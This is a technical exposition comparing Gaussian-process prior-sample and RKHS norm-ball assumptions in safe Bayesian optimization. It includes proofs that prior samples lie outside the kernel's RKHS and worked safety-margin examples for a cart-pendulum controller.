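# Gaussian-process prior samples and RKHS functions as models of an unknown safety function

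## Two assumptions behind Gaussian-process safety guarantees

Safe exploration means learning how an unknown system behaves by running trials, without ever running one that does harm. The problem arises when a trial could damage a machine or hurt a person, such as a flying robot or a patient receiving electrical brain stimulation. Many safe exploration algorithms model the unknown quantity with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. They come with a theorem guaranteeing that the algorithm never tries an unsafe input, with a probability the user chooses, say 95 per cent. Every such theorem needs an assumption about the unknown function, and the literature relies mainly on two. The first is that the function is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and the second is that it is fixed and has limited size and roughness. These assumptions make different claims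 about the function, although they lead to nearly the same code.

### A gain to tune and a limit to respect

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a cart that must keep a pendulum upright while following jumps in its target position. The cart's controller has four gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts, and the engineer tunes one of them between −10 and −2. Each trial is a 30-second run that returns one noisy measurement of the cart's performance.

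The example has no safety limit, but we can add one by supposing that a score below some threshold h means swings violent enough to damage the rig. If x is the gain and f(x) is the expected score of a run, with higher scores better, then x is safe when f(x) ≥ h, and f is the safety function. The engineer does not know f and can learn about it only by running the cart.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the loop that a whole family of algorithms shares. The family takes its name from SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. Stripped down, it runs as follows:

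1. Start from at least one input that the engineer already knows to be safe, and measure f there.
2. From all the measurements so far, compute a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on f(x) for every candidate x.
3. Put into the safe set every x with l(x) ≥ h, and choose the next trial from this set only.
4. Run the trial, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

Within the safe set, the algorithm looks for inputs that might be best and inputs whose measurement might expand the set. Among these, it tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds. It always judges safety by the lower bound. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the rule to the controller of a four-rotor drone, and *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses it to tune the parameters of a communication network. Some versions, such as the one in *Bayesian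 Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), also need a limit on how steeply f can change, which they use to extend the safe set outward from points already in it.

If l(x) ≤ f(x) at every x and in every round, then l(x) ≥ h implies f(x) ≥ h, and no trial is unsafe. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the bounds, and measurements alone cannot supply them, because any finite set of readings is consistent with a function that drops below h between two neighbouring gains. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point for unknown dynamics, where nobody can certify any policy as safe without some structural assumption.

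### From measurements to a band

The structure comes from a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how alike two inputs are. A kernel must be symmetric. For any inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) must also be positive semidefinite, which means that Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0 whatever the numbers cᵢ. Two kinds dominate in practice. With r for the distance between x and x′, they are:

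- squared-exponential: k = exp(−r²/2ℓ²)
- Matérn with ν = 1/2: k = exp(−r/ℓ)
- Matérn with ν = 3/2: k = (1 + √3 r/ℓ) exp(−√3 r/ℓ)

The Matérn family has a member for every positive ν; these two have short formulas.

The length scale ℓ sets how far the influence of one input reaches. The squared-exponential kernel falls from 1 at distance zero to 0.61 at one length scale and 0.01 at three. The Matérn kernel's parameter ν sets the smoothness of the functions sampled from the Gaussian process. At ν = 1/2 these functions are so jagged that they have no derivative almost anywhere. They become smoother as ν grows, and in the limit the Matérn kernel becomes the squared-exponential kernel, whose sampled functions have derivatives of every order. Stenger and colleagues report that the most common choice in safe controller tuning is ν = 3/2 with short length scales.

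A Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel k assigns a random value to every input, such that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix K. One outcome of the process is a whole function, called a *prior sample*.

Now suppose the engineer has n measurements yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + noise, with independent normal noise of variance λ. Conditioning the process on them gives a new Gaussian process, the posterior, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

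μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y is the column of measurements, I is the identity matrix, and k(x), with a single argument, is the column of values k(x₁, x), …, k(xₙ, x). With the kernel and λ fixed, the measurements y affect only the posterior mean. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) depends on where the engineer measured, so a surprising reading shifts the estimate without widening the uncertainty.

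A *confidence band* is the family of intervals μ(x) ± βσ(x), one for each input, meant to contain f at all inputs simultaneously and in every round. The multiplier β can determine whether the algorithm may try an input. For example, with the squared-exponential kernel, λ = 0.01, a threshold h = 0.5 and a single reading of 2 at the starting gain, the posterior mean half a length scale away is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The lower bound there is 0.79 with β = 2, so the algorithm may try that gain, but it falls to 0.31 with β = 3, so the algorithm may not. At a full length scale, the standard deviation has risen to 0.80 and the lower bound is below h for both values of β.

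### The space of functions that a kernel generates

The same kernel also generates a space of ordinary functions with nothing random about them. Fix one argument at x, and k(·, x) is a function of the other; for the kernels above it is a bump centred at x. Take all finite sums of such bumps,

f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ),

with weights of either sign, and give each sum the norm

‖f‖ₖ = √( Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

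Adding the limits of all sequences of these sums that converge in this norm gives the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. A Hilbert space is a vector space with an inner product and no missing limits. This one is called "reproducing" because f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, meaning that the inner product of f with the bump at x is the value of f at x. Each kernel has exactly one RKHS, so choosing a kernel also determines the RKHS.

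The RKHS norm grows with a function's height and roughness. A single squared-exponential bump of height 1 has norm 1. Subtracting an identical bump centred half a length scale away, then rescaling the difference to range from −1 to 1, gives a function with the same maximum absolute value but a norm of about 1.63. The functions whose norm is at most B form the *RKHS ball* of radius B.

### What each assumption commits its user to

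The *prior-sample assumption* is that the safety function is a random draw from a Gaussian process the user specifies. The *norm-ball assumption* is that the safety function is fixed and lies in the RKHS ball of radius B, where the user specifies B.

| | Prior-sample assumption | Norm-ball assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What is random | The safety function and the measurement noise | The measurement noise, and through it the algorithm's choice of inputs |
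| What is fixed | The prior: its mean function and kernel | The safety function itself |
| What the user must supply | The right prior, including length scale and ν, and the noise variance | A kernel whose RKHS contains the function, the number B, and a limit on the noise |
| What "with probability 1 − δ" ranges over | Draws of the function and the noise together | Repetitions of the noise, for any one function in the ball |

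The first column is Bayesian, so probability describes the user's uncertainty about f. The second is frequentist, and Fiedler and colleagues state explicitly that probability in their setting concerns the data-generating process, not the function.

The last row of the table matters in practice. Suppose δ = 0.05 and a workshop owns 1,000 rigs. If the prior-sample assumption holds, the rigs' safety functions are 1,000 draws from the prior, and tuning each rig once leads to an unsafe trial on at most 50 of them on average. But the guarantee still allows tuning to fail nearly every time on a certain kind of rig, as long as that kind is rare under the prior.

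Under the norm-ball assumption, if an engineer tunes one rig 1,000 times from scratch with fresh noise, at most 50 of those runs go wrong on average. This bound holds for every rig whose function lies in the ball, so it is the more natural guarantee for an engineer who owns only one. However, it requires knowing the number B, which cannot be measured directly. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the user knows B and that each component of the true dynamics differs from a prior model by a function of RKHS norm at most B.

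In practice, the choice of β often follows neither column. Stenger and colleagues find that most applications set β to a constant, usually 2 or 3, because the theoretical multipliers are often conservative and depend on a norm bound. Two standard deviations would be reasonable for one input under the prior-sample assumption, since a normal variable falls that close to its mean about 95 per cent of the time. But in the loop, the band must hold at every input and in every round at once.

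### Why the two are easy to confuse

The formulas for μ and σ are the same under both assumptions. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) studies an algorithm that always tries the input with the largest upper bound μ(x) + βσ(x), and analyses it once for prior samples and once for functions of bounded RKHS norm. The two versions of the algorithm differ only in the multiplier β. In the second analysis, the Gaussian process is only a way to compute an estimate and a width, not a belief about f, and Srinivas and colleagues describe its prior and noise model as misspecified. Safe-exploration papers now routinely mix the two vocabularies. For instance, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) models its unknown functions with Gaussian processes and, a sentence or two later, requires frequentist confidence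 intervals.

There is also a mathematical reason for the confusion. The posterior mean is identical to the estimate from *kernel ridge regression*, a method that involves no prior over functions at all. Kernel ridge regression searches the RKHS for the function that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖ₖ²,

a compromise between fitting the data and keeping the norm small. To solve it, split any candidate f into a sum of bumps at the measured inputs and a remainder orthogonal to all of those bumps. By the reproducing property the remainder is zero at every measured input. It does nothing for the fit and only adds to the norm, so the best f has no remainder. What is left is f = Σᵢ aᵢ k(·, xᵢ), and the objective becomes ‖y − Ka‖² + λaᵀKa, where a is the column of weights. The choice a = (K + λI)⁻¹y minimises it, which gives f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y. That is μ(x), symbol for symbol. Kanagawa, Hennig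 and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, trace the result to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. (They average the squared errors over the n measurements, so their penalty is λ/n.)

The standard deviation σ(x) also has a second meaning under the RKHS assumption. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, when the measurements are noise-free, it equals the largest error the estimate μ(x) can make at x on any function of RKHS norm at most 1. The interval μ(x) ± Bσ(x) therefore contains, with certainty, the value at x of every function that fits the data and has RKHS norm at most B.

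The two assumptions describe different sets of functions. The estimate μ always lies in the RKHS because it is a finite sum of bumps. But if the kernel's RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels, a sample from the prior with that kernel lies outside the RKHS with probability one. Such a sample has infinite RKHS norm, so it violates the RKHS assumption for every choice of B. Srinivas and colleagues therefore wrote that neither of their two theorems "encompasses the other".

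## Proofs that prior samples lie outside the kernel's function space

A prior sample has infinite RKHS norm, even though it can look like an RKHS function on a plot and both come from the same kernel. We can show this by writing both as sums of the same basis functions and comparing the coefficients.

### One series with two kinds of coefficient

Suppose the inputs fill a closed and bounded region, such as the interval [0, 1], and the kernel is continuous. Averaging a function g against the kernel gives a new function,

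(Tg)(x) = ∫ k(x, x′) g(x′) dx′.

For certain functions φ the averaging does nothing except multiply by a constant, so that Tφ = λφ. These are the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, and the constants are its *eigenvalues*. Number them so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … > 0, and scale each eigenfunction so that ∫ φᵢ² = 1. For many common kernels the later eigenfunctions oscillate faster. Mercer's theorem, from 1909, rebuilds the kernel from these pieces:

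k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′).

The RKHS then consists of exactly the functions

f = Σᵢ αᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ, with ‖f‖ₖ² = Σᵢ αᵢ² < ∞.

A prior sample has a matching series, the *Karhunen–Loève expansion*:

F = Σᵢ Zᵢ √λᵢ φᵢ,

where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal variables. The building blocks √λᵢ φᵢ are the same in both series, and each has RKHS norm 1. The coefficients of an RKHS function must shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum. Those of a prior sample never shrink, since the millionth has the same distribution as the first.

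The sum of the first m terms of the sample's series, F_m, lies in the RKHS and has squared norm Z₁² + … + Z_m². Each square has mean 1, so the expected squared norm of F_m is m, which grows without limit as we add terms.

Those extra terms may barely change the function. Steinwart's *Convergence Types and Rates in Generic Karhunen-Loève Expansions* (2014) shows that the average squared error from cutting off the series, integrated over the inputs, equals the sum of the omitted eigenvalues. For example, Brownian motion on [0, 1], the continuous-time version of a random walk, has kernel min(x, x′) and eigenvalues 1/((i − ½)²π²). These add up to ½, and those after the tenth add up to about 0.01, so the first ten terms account for about 98 per cent of the variance of a path. The remaining 2 per cent comes from infinitely many terms, each of which adds 1, on average, to the squared RKHS norm.

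### From a diverging average to a proof

Kanagawa and colleagues warn that this heuristic argument does not prove that F itself has infinite norm, although they find it in several standard books. The Karhunen–Loève series converges in the mean-square sense, that is, the average of (F(x) − F_m(x))² goes to zero at each x. Convergence in the RKHS norm is a much stronger property, and without it we cannot necessarily infer the norm of F from the norms of the F_m. The argument also has a second gap, because a random quantity can have an infinite average and still be finite every time. For example, a game that pays 2ⁿ pounds if the first head comes on toss n has an infinite expected payout, although every payout is finite.

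Computing the coefficients from the sample itself closes both gaps. Multiplying F by φᵢ, integrating, and dividing by √λᵢ gives Zᵢ. The same operation on an RKHS function gives αᵢ. So if F were in the RKHS, the Zᵢ would be its coefficients there, and the sum of their squares would be finite. But by the law of large numbers, with probability one, (Z₁² + … + Z_m²)/m tends to 1, so the sum is infinite and F lies outside the RKHS.

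Parzen stated this result in 1961. *Zero-one laws for Gaussian processes* (Kallianpur, 1970) laid the groundwork for a far more general one by proving that, for a broad class of linear function spaces, a Gaussian process's samples lie in the space with probability 0 or 1. In 1973 Driscoll turned this into a test that applies to any candidate RKHS, not just that of the process's own kernel. Driscoll's version had some restrictions that Fortet later avoided, and Lukić and Beder developed the theory further in *Stochastic processes with sample paths in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2001).

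The test works as follows. Let r be a second kernel whose RKHS contains the RKHS of k. Measure each building block of k in the norm that belongs to r, and add the squares:

S = Σᵢ ‖√λᵢ φᵢ‖ᵣ².

A sample from the prior with kernel k lies in the RKHS of r with probability one if S is finite and probability zero if S is infinite. This result is known as Driscoll's theorem, or Driscoll's zero-one law. S is finite exactly when the inclusion of the RKHS of k in the RKHS of r is a Hilbert–Schmidt map.

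Setting r = k tests a kernel against its own RKHS. Every building block then has norm 1, so S is the number of building blocks. The squared-exponential and Matérn kernels have infinitely many on any interval, so S is infinite and their samples lie outside the RKHS.

If a kernel's RKHS is finite-dimensional, prior samples lie in it. For example, the RKHS of k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ contains only the straight lines a + bx, with squared norm a² + b², and a prior sample is the line Z₁ + Z₂x, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The two assumptions still differ, because the norm-ball assumption also requires the norm to be at most some limit B. The sample's norm exceeds B with probability exp(−B²/2), which is about 1.1 per cent when B = 3. Steinwart (2026), in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel*, dismisses the finite-dimensional case as covering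 almost nothing of interest. That is a little harsh, since the case includes an engineer's model of a machine as a weighted sum of five known effects. But safe-exploration algorithms usually use kernels with infinite-dimensional RKHSs.

### How much rougher the samples are

Brownian motion shows the difference most directly. Its RKHS consists of the functions f that start at 0 and are the integral of a derivative f′ with ∫ f′² finite, and the squared norm ‖f‖ₖ² is ∫ f′². If [0, 1] is divided into n equal steps, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the squared change of f over each step by 1/n times the integral of f′² over that step. The squared changes therefore sum to at most ‖f‖ₖ²/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

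The change in a Brownian path over a step of length 1/n is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/n, so the squares of the n changes add up to 1 on average, however large n is. Lévy proved that the sum also converges to 1 for almost every individual path. Dudley (1973), in *Sample Functions of the Gaussian Process*, showed that this holds whenever the longest step in the nth partition shrinks faster than 1/log n, as equal steps of length 1/n do. For every function in the RKHS the sum converges to 0, so almost no Brownian path is in the RKHS.

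For other kernels we need a finer scale of roughness, which Sobolev spaces provide. A function is in the Sobolev space of order t if its derivatives up to order t are square-integrable, so a higher order means a smoother function. For periodic functions on [0, 1], the definition extends to fractional t by requiring that the squared Fourier coefficients at frequency m, multiplied by m²ᵗ, have a finite sum over m.

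The periodic Sobolev kernel of order s is

k(x, x′) = 1 + 2 Σₘ m⁻²ˢ cos(2πm(x − x′)),

and its RKHS is the periodic Sobolev space of order s. A sample has coefficients of the form Z m⁻ˢ, with a fresh normal variable Z for each sine and each cosine. Weighted for order t, their squares have an expected sum proportional to

Σₘ m²ᵗ⁻²ˢ,

which is finite exactly when t < s − ½. The samples therefore lie in every order below s − ½, half an order short of the RKHS. With s = 2, an RKHS function has a square-integrable second derivative. A sample has a square-integrable first derivative but not a second.

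In d dimensions the gap grows to d/2. The Matérn kernel with parameter ν has an RKHS equivalent to the Sobolev space of order ν + d/2, while its samples lie in the Sobolev spaces of order below ν. Both orders follow from the kernel's *spectral density*, the average power of a sample at each frequency, which falls off like R^−(2ν+d) at frequencies of magnitude R. The squared RKHS norm divides a function's power at each frequency by this density, so it weights the power by R^(2ν+d), the weight for order ν + d/2. The squared Sobolev norm of order t weights the power by R^(2t). Since the number of frequencies near magnitude R grows like R^(d−1), their contribution to a sample's squared order-t norm scales like R^(2t−2ν−1), and the total over all R is finite only if t < ν.

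The smoothness of the samples stays at ν whatever the dimension, but the RKHS gets smoother as inputs are added. Stenger and colleagues found that ν = 3/2 is the most common choice in safe controller tuning. With this choice, if an engineer tunes one gain of the cart, the samples have order just under 1.5 and the RKHS has order 2. If the engineer tunes all four gains together, the order of the samples is unchanged, but that of the RKHS rises to 3.5. The norm-ball assumption has then become a much stronger claim about smoothness, although the kernel's code is the same and nothing in the physics of the cart justifies the change.

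### A larger space that holds the samples

If the samples just miss one RKHS, perhaps a slightly larger one would hold them. Steinwart's *powered* RKHS makes this precise. Choose a power θ between 0 and 1 and replace each eigenvalue λᵢ by λᵢ^θ. The new space consists of the functions

f = Σᵢ αᵢ λᵢ^(θ/2) φᵢ, with Σᵢ αᵢ² < ∞.

At θ = 1 the powered space is the original RKHS. Small eigenvalues grow when raised to a lower power, so a smaller θ admits rougher functions. A prior sample has coefficients Zᵢ λᵢ^((1−θ)/2) in the new building blocks, and the expected sum of their squares is Σᵢ λᵢ^(1−θ). If this sum is finite, the samples lie in the powered space with probability one; otherwise, they do so with probability zero.

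But θ cannot be too small, because the new space must also be an RKHS, and for that Σᵢ λᵢ^θ φᵢ(x)² must be finite at every x. For the periodic Sobolev kernel, whose eigenvalues fall like i⁻²ˢ, the two requirements together are

1/(2s) < θ < 1 − 1/(2s).

When s = 2, the construction works for any θ between ¼ and ¾, but when s = 1 it fails because both limits equal ½ and there is no θ between them. It also fails for Brownian motion, whose eigenvalues fall at the same rate as in the s = 1 case.

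Samples that lie outside their own kernel's RKHS may still lie in another RKHS, but Steinwart proved in 2026 that no RKHS contains the Brownian paths. The same holds for samples from the Matérn kernel with ν = ½ on an interval. In general, an RKHS that contains the Matérn samples exists if and only if ν > d/2, where d is the input dimension.

This limits the common claim that a sample lies in an RKHS only slightly larger than the kernel's own. For ν = 3/2, the claim holds only with one or two inputs. An engineer who believes the prior-sample assumption with that kernel, but wants to use a theorem about RKHS functions, can switch to a Matérn kernel with ν = ½ if there is one input, because its RKHS contains the samples. For the four-gain cart, no kernel has an RKHS that contains them. A product of one-dimensional Matérn kernels, one per input, avoids the problem because Steinwart's condition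 becomes ν > ½ regardless of the number of inputs. Even where a larger RKHS exists, the sample's norm in it is random, and although the norm is finite, no fixed B bounds it for every draw.

The squared-exponential kernel is the mildest case. Its eigenvalues fall faster than any power of i, so Σᵢ λᵢ^(1−θ) is finite for every θ below 1, and the samples lie in every powered space except the original. Karvonen (2023), in *Small sample spaces for Gaussian processes*, considers powers too blunt an instrument here, since even θ = 0.99 loosens the condition on the coefficients by an exponentially growing factor. A different expansion shows how small the gap really is. In one dimension the kernel factors as

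exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²) = exp(−x²/2ℓ²) exp(−x′²/2ℓ²) Σₙ (xx′/ℓ²)ⁿ/n!,

where n runs from 0, and so a sample has the form

F(x) = exp(−x²/2ℓ²) Σₙ Zₙ (x/ℓ)ⁿ/√(n!).

An RKHS function has the same form with square-summable coefficients aₙ in place of the Zₙ. Karvonen relaxes that condition to Σ aₙ²/cₙ < ∞ for some growing sequence cₙ, and proves that the relaxed space contains the samples exactly when Σ 1/cₙ is finite. The sequence cₙ = n² meets this condition, but cₙ = n grows slightly too slowly. There is no smallest space of this kind that contains the samples, because for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly.

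### The RKHS, the sample paths and the support

Some of the confusion in the literature comes from a third set, the *support* of the prior. A continuous function g belongs to the support if, for every ε > 0, a sample has a positive probability of staying within ε of g at all inputs. Karvonen recounts that the support is the closure of the RKHS, which is the set of continuous functions that RKHS functions can approximate to any accuracy, uniformly over the inputs. For the squared-exponential and Matérn kernels on a closed and bounded region, the support contains every continuous function.

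| | Brownian kernel on [0, 1] | Squared-exponential kernel on [0, 1] | Probability that a sample belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RKHS | Functions that start at 0 and have a square-integrable derivative | Power series as above, with square-summable coefficients | 0 |
| Typical sample paths | Continuous functions with no derivative anywhere | Power series as above, with coefficients that do not shrink | 1 |
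| Support | All continuous functions that start at 0 | All continuous functions | 1 |

The function |x − ½| has a kink at x = ½. It is in the support of the squared-exponential prior, so a sample has a positive probability of staying within 0.01 of it across the whole interval. But with probability one, a sample has no kink. The factorial in the series above outweighs any growth in the Zₙ, so the series converges at every x and its sum has derivatives of every order. The samples are also *analytic*, meaning that a power series represents them around each point, so their values on any short interval determine them everywhere else.

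Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, confuse the prior's support with its sample paths. They write that the sample space of the squared-exponential kernel equals the space of continuous functions, and they contrast this with the analytic functions to which the norm-ball assumption restricts the user. The space of continuous functions is the support. The samples are analytic too, and they differ from RKHS functions only in how fast their coefficients shrink. The error seems to come from defining the sample space as all series Σ fᵢ φᵢ with arbitrary coefficients fᵢ. A sample's coefficients are not arbitrary, because the prior gives fᵢ the variance λᵢ.

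The same paper treats the prior-sample assumption as valid whatever the kernel's length scale and amplitude, because these settings change only the probability of a function and never make it zero. But any single function already has probability zero under such a prior, and only the probability of landing within ε of it is positive. The amplitude also matters. If the prior standard deviation doubles, the squared coefficients of a sample, measured in the original building blocks, average 4 instead of 1. By the law of large numbers, this holds for almost every sample, so the set of functions whose squared coefficients average 1 has probability one under the first prior and zero under the second. By contrast, doubling the standard deviation leaves the same functions in the RKHS and halves their norms.

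These proofs undercut the claim by Lederer and colleagues that theirs is the weaker assumption. A guarantee that holds for 95 per cent of draws from the prior could fail on every function in the RKHS, since those functions together have prior probability zero. The proofs do not affect the error bound that Lederer and colleagues derive, which uses the normal distribution of the function's values and a limit on its steepness.

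The support explains why the two models can agree so well in practice. RKHS functions come arbitrarily close to any sample, so one can always replace a sample with an RKHS function that has a small error, though a smaller error requires a larger norm. For Brownian motion, the first m terms of the series have a norm of about √m and a root-mean-square error of about 1/(π√m). The error is therefore roughly 0.32 divided by the norm, so cutting it to a tenth requires ten times the norm. For the squared-exponential kernel, the same cut requires a much smaller increase in the norm, because the kernel's eigenvalues fall so fast.

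Data do not bring the samples into the RKHS either. The posterior mean lies in the RKHS, but a function drawn from the posterior does not. One way to produce such a draw is to take a prior sample F, simulate noisy readings ỹ of it at the measured inputs, and correct F by the mismatch with the real readings y:

F(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ (y − ỹ).

The correction, like the posterior mean, is a finite sum of kernel functions, so it lies in the RKHS. If the corrected function were also in the RKHS, then subtracting the correction would show that F is too, which happens with probability zero. After a thousand measurements, the posterior draws lie closer together but are exactly as rough as before. Their mean is smoother than any of them because averaging cancels the rough parts.

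### Does any of this matter on a computer?

Software stores a function as its values at n grid points. If the kernel matrix K is invertible, some RKHS function passes through any such list of values v, and the one with the smallest norm has squared norm vᵀK⁻¹v, which is finite. Restricting the kernel to the n points makes its RKHS finite-dimensional, and a sample restricted to those points belongs to it. Norms computed on a fixed grid are therefore always finite, even when the full sample lies outside the original RKHS.

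The size of the finite norm says otherwise. To draw a sample on the grid, software factors K as LLᵀ and computes v = Lz, where z is a column of n independent standard normal variables. Substituting this into the formula gives

vᵀK⁻¹v = zᵀz = z₁² + … + zₙ².

This sum has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, so its mean is n and its variance is 2n. On 1,000 points the norm is close to √1000, or 31.6, and about 95 per cent of draws fall within 1.4 of that figure. The norm is close to 100 on 10,000 points and 1,000 on a million. These figures do not depend on the kernel, its length scale or the number of input dimensions.

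For a function f in the RKHS, the grid norm can rise as points are added, because the interpolating function has more values to match. But it never exceeds ‖f‖ₖ, because f itself is one of the candidates for that interpolating function. For the Brownian motion kernel, the squared grid norm on n equal steps is n times the sum of the squared changes. As n increases, this converges to ∫ f′² for an RKHS function but grows roughly in proportion to n for a Brownian path.

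The choice of grid can therefore determine whether simulated functions satisfy a norm bound. With B = 10, about half of prior samples on a 100-point grid fall inside the RKHS ball. On a 200-point grid, fewer than one in 100 million do, although a plot of the samples would look the same. If an engineer picks B by drawing samples on a coarse grid, the bound will hold on that grid but not on finer ones.

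The objection still partly holds for the squared-exponential kernel. With ℓ = 0.2 on the interval [0, 1], all but a few dozen of the 1,000 components of a grid sample are smaller than the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, so nearly all of the norm of 31.6 comes from components that no sensor could detect. With a Matérn kernel at ν = ½ or 3/2, the components shrink much more slowly, and more of the extra norm comes from roughness that fine enough measurements could detect. No finite set of measurements can show that the norm is infinite, though, because some RKHS function always fits the readings.

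## What a bound on the RKHS norm says about the safety function

Assuming that the safety function f has an RKHS norm of at most B restricts f before the first trial. The bound limits how far f can be from zero and how quickly it can change, and the kernel determines which shapes f can have at all. An engineer can compare these restrictions with the machine's behavior, but can't do the same with the norm itself.

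### Limits on height and slope

Both limits come from the reproducing property, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which an inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms. Since k(·, x) has norm √k(x, x),

|f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ √k(x, x) ≤ B √k(x, x).

With a kernel of variance 1, f therefore stays between −B and B everywhere. The same step applied to a difference gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |⟨f, k(·, x) − k(·, x′)⟩| ≤ B d(x, x′),

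where d(x, x′) = √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)) is the *kernel distance* between the two inputs. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this second inequality as folklore. It makes the RKHS norm a cap on the change in f per unit of distance, provided that the kernel measures the distance.

With the squared-exponential kernel, the kernel distance between two inputs r apart is √(2 − 2 exp(−r²/2ℓ²)), which is at most r/ℓ. The slope of f is therefore at most B/ℓ. This limit is tight, because the function B(x/ℓ) exp(−x²/2ℓ²) has norm B and slope B/ℓ at x = 0. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, the limit is √3 B/ℓ.

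For the Matérn kernel with ν = ½, a bound on the RKHS norm does not limit the slope of f. The kernel distance is close to √(2r/ℓ) when r is small, so f can change by up to 0.045B between inputs a thousandth of a length scale apart, compared with 0.001B for the squared-exponential kernel. The kernel exp(−r/ℓ) itself never has a slope steeper than 1/ℓ, but its RKHS on [0, 1] contains x^(3/4), which is infinitely steep at 0. Fiedler warns that a limit on the slope of a kernel does not carry over to the functions in its RKHS.

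A norm of at most B implies both limits, but a function can satisfy both and still have a norm far above B, because the norm accumulates over the whole range of inputs. A sum of m bumps of height 1, many length scales apart, has a norm of about √m. With B = 2, f can reach height 2 at one place or height 1 at about four distant places. So a safety function that stays near 1 over a wide range of gains needs a larger B than one that reaches 1 once, even though it varies less.

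### One gain known to be safe

Suppose the engineer knows that f(x₀) = 1 exactly, the safety threshold is h = 0, the norm bound is B = 2, and the kernel is squared-exponential with variance 1. Then f(x) ≥ 1 − 2d(x, x₀), which is at least zero when the kernel distance d(x, x₀) is at most ½. If r is the ordinary distance between x and x₀, this requires exp(−r²/2ℓ²) ≥ 0.875, so every input within about 0.52 length scales of x₀ is certainly safe. If ℓ = 1 and x₀ is a gain of −6, the engineer can safely try any gain from about −6.5 to −5.5.

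This calculation is slightly conservative because the reading f(x₀) = 1 already accounts for 1 of the 4 units of squared norm that B = 2 allows, which leaves a norm of √3 for the rest of f. Using this smaller norm extends the certainly safe region to 0.54ℓ. Just beyond that distance, the ball contains a function that matches the reading but is unsafe. The simpler interval μ(x) ± Bσ(x) does not make this correction and guarantees safety only up to 0.47ℓ.

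Under the prior-sample assumption with the same kernel, the same reading leaves the safety of every other input uncertain. At a distance of 0.52ℓ from x₀, f is normal with mean 0.875 and standard deviation 0.484, so the input on each side has a 3.5 per cent probability of being unsafe. The two inputs are almost never both unsafe, because a sample that drops steeply on one side of x₀ usually climbs on the other, so the probability that at least one is unsafe is about 7 per cent.

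The comparison depends heavily on B, as the following figures for the same reading show.

| B | Distance within which 1 − B·d(x, x₀) ≥ 0 | Probability under the prior that an input at that distance is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.71ℓ | 11% |
| 2 | 0.52ℓ | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.34ℓ | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.20ℓ | less than 0.0001% |

A small B is therefore a strong claim. An engineer who sets B = 1.5 rules out an event that has a probability of about one in nine under the prior.

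### Smoothness and analyticity

B governs size, but the kernel alone governs membership, and here the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels part company. The Matérn RKHS, a Sobolev space of order ν + d/2, asks for a finite number of derivatives. The squared-exponential RKHS restricts them all. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (the Gaussian kernel is another name for the squared-exponential), show that in one dimension the nth derivative of f is at most

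B ℓ⁻ⁿ √((2n)! / (2ⁿ n!)).

For the squared exponential kernel with unit variance and lengthscale ℓ, a bound B on the RKHS norm caps the magnitude of the slope at B/ℓ, the second derivative at √3 B/ℓ² and the fourth at 10.2 B/ℓ⁴. The caps grow slowly enough with the order of the derivative that every function in the space is analytic, like the prior samples.

The squared-exponential RKHS on [0, 1] contains no polynomial except zero, while the Matérn RKHSs on bounded sets contain all polynomials. Karvonen (2021) works this out in *Bumps and polynomials in RKHSs of translation-invariant kernels*. On the whole real line, every function in a squared-exponential or Matérn RKHS tends to zero far from the origin, and the RKHS on an interval consists of the same functions restricted to that interval. If the squared-exponential RKHS on [0, 1] contained the constant 1, some function in the RKHS on the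 whole line would equal 1 on [0, 1]. That function would be analytic, so it would equal 1 everywhere and could not tend to zero. The same argument excludes every other nonzero polynomial. Matérn functions need not be analytic, so one can equal a polynomial on the interval and still fall to zero outside it. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) traces the exclusion of nonzero constants to a 2008 textbook by Steinwart and Christmann, and the exclusion of polynomials to Minh in 2010.

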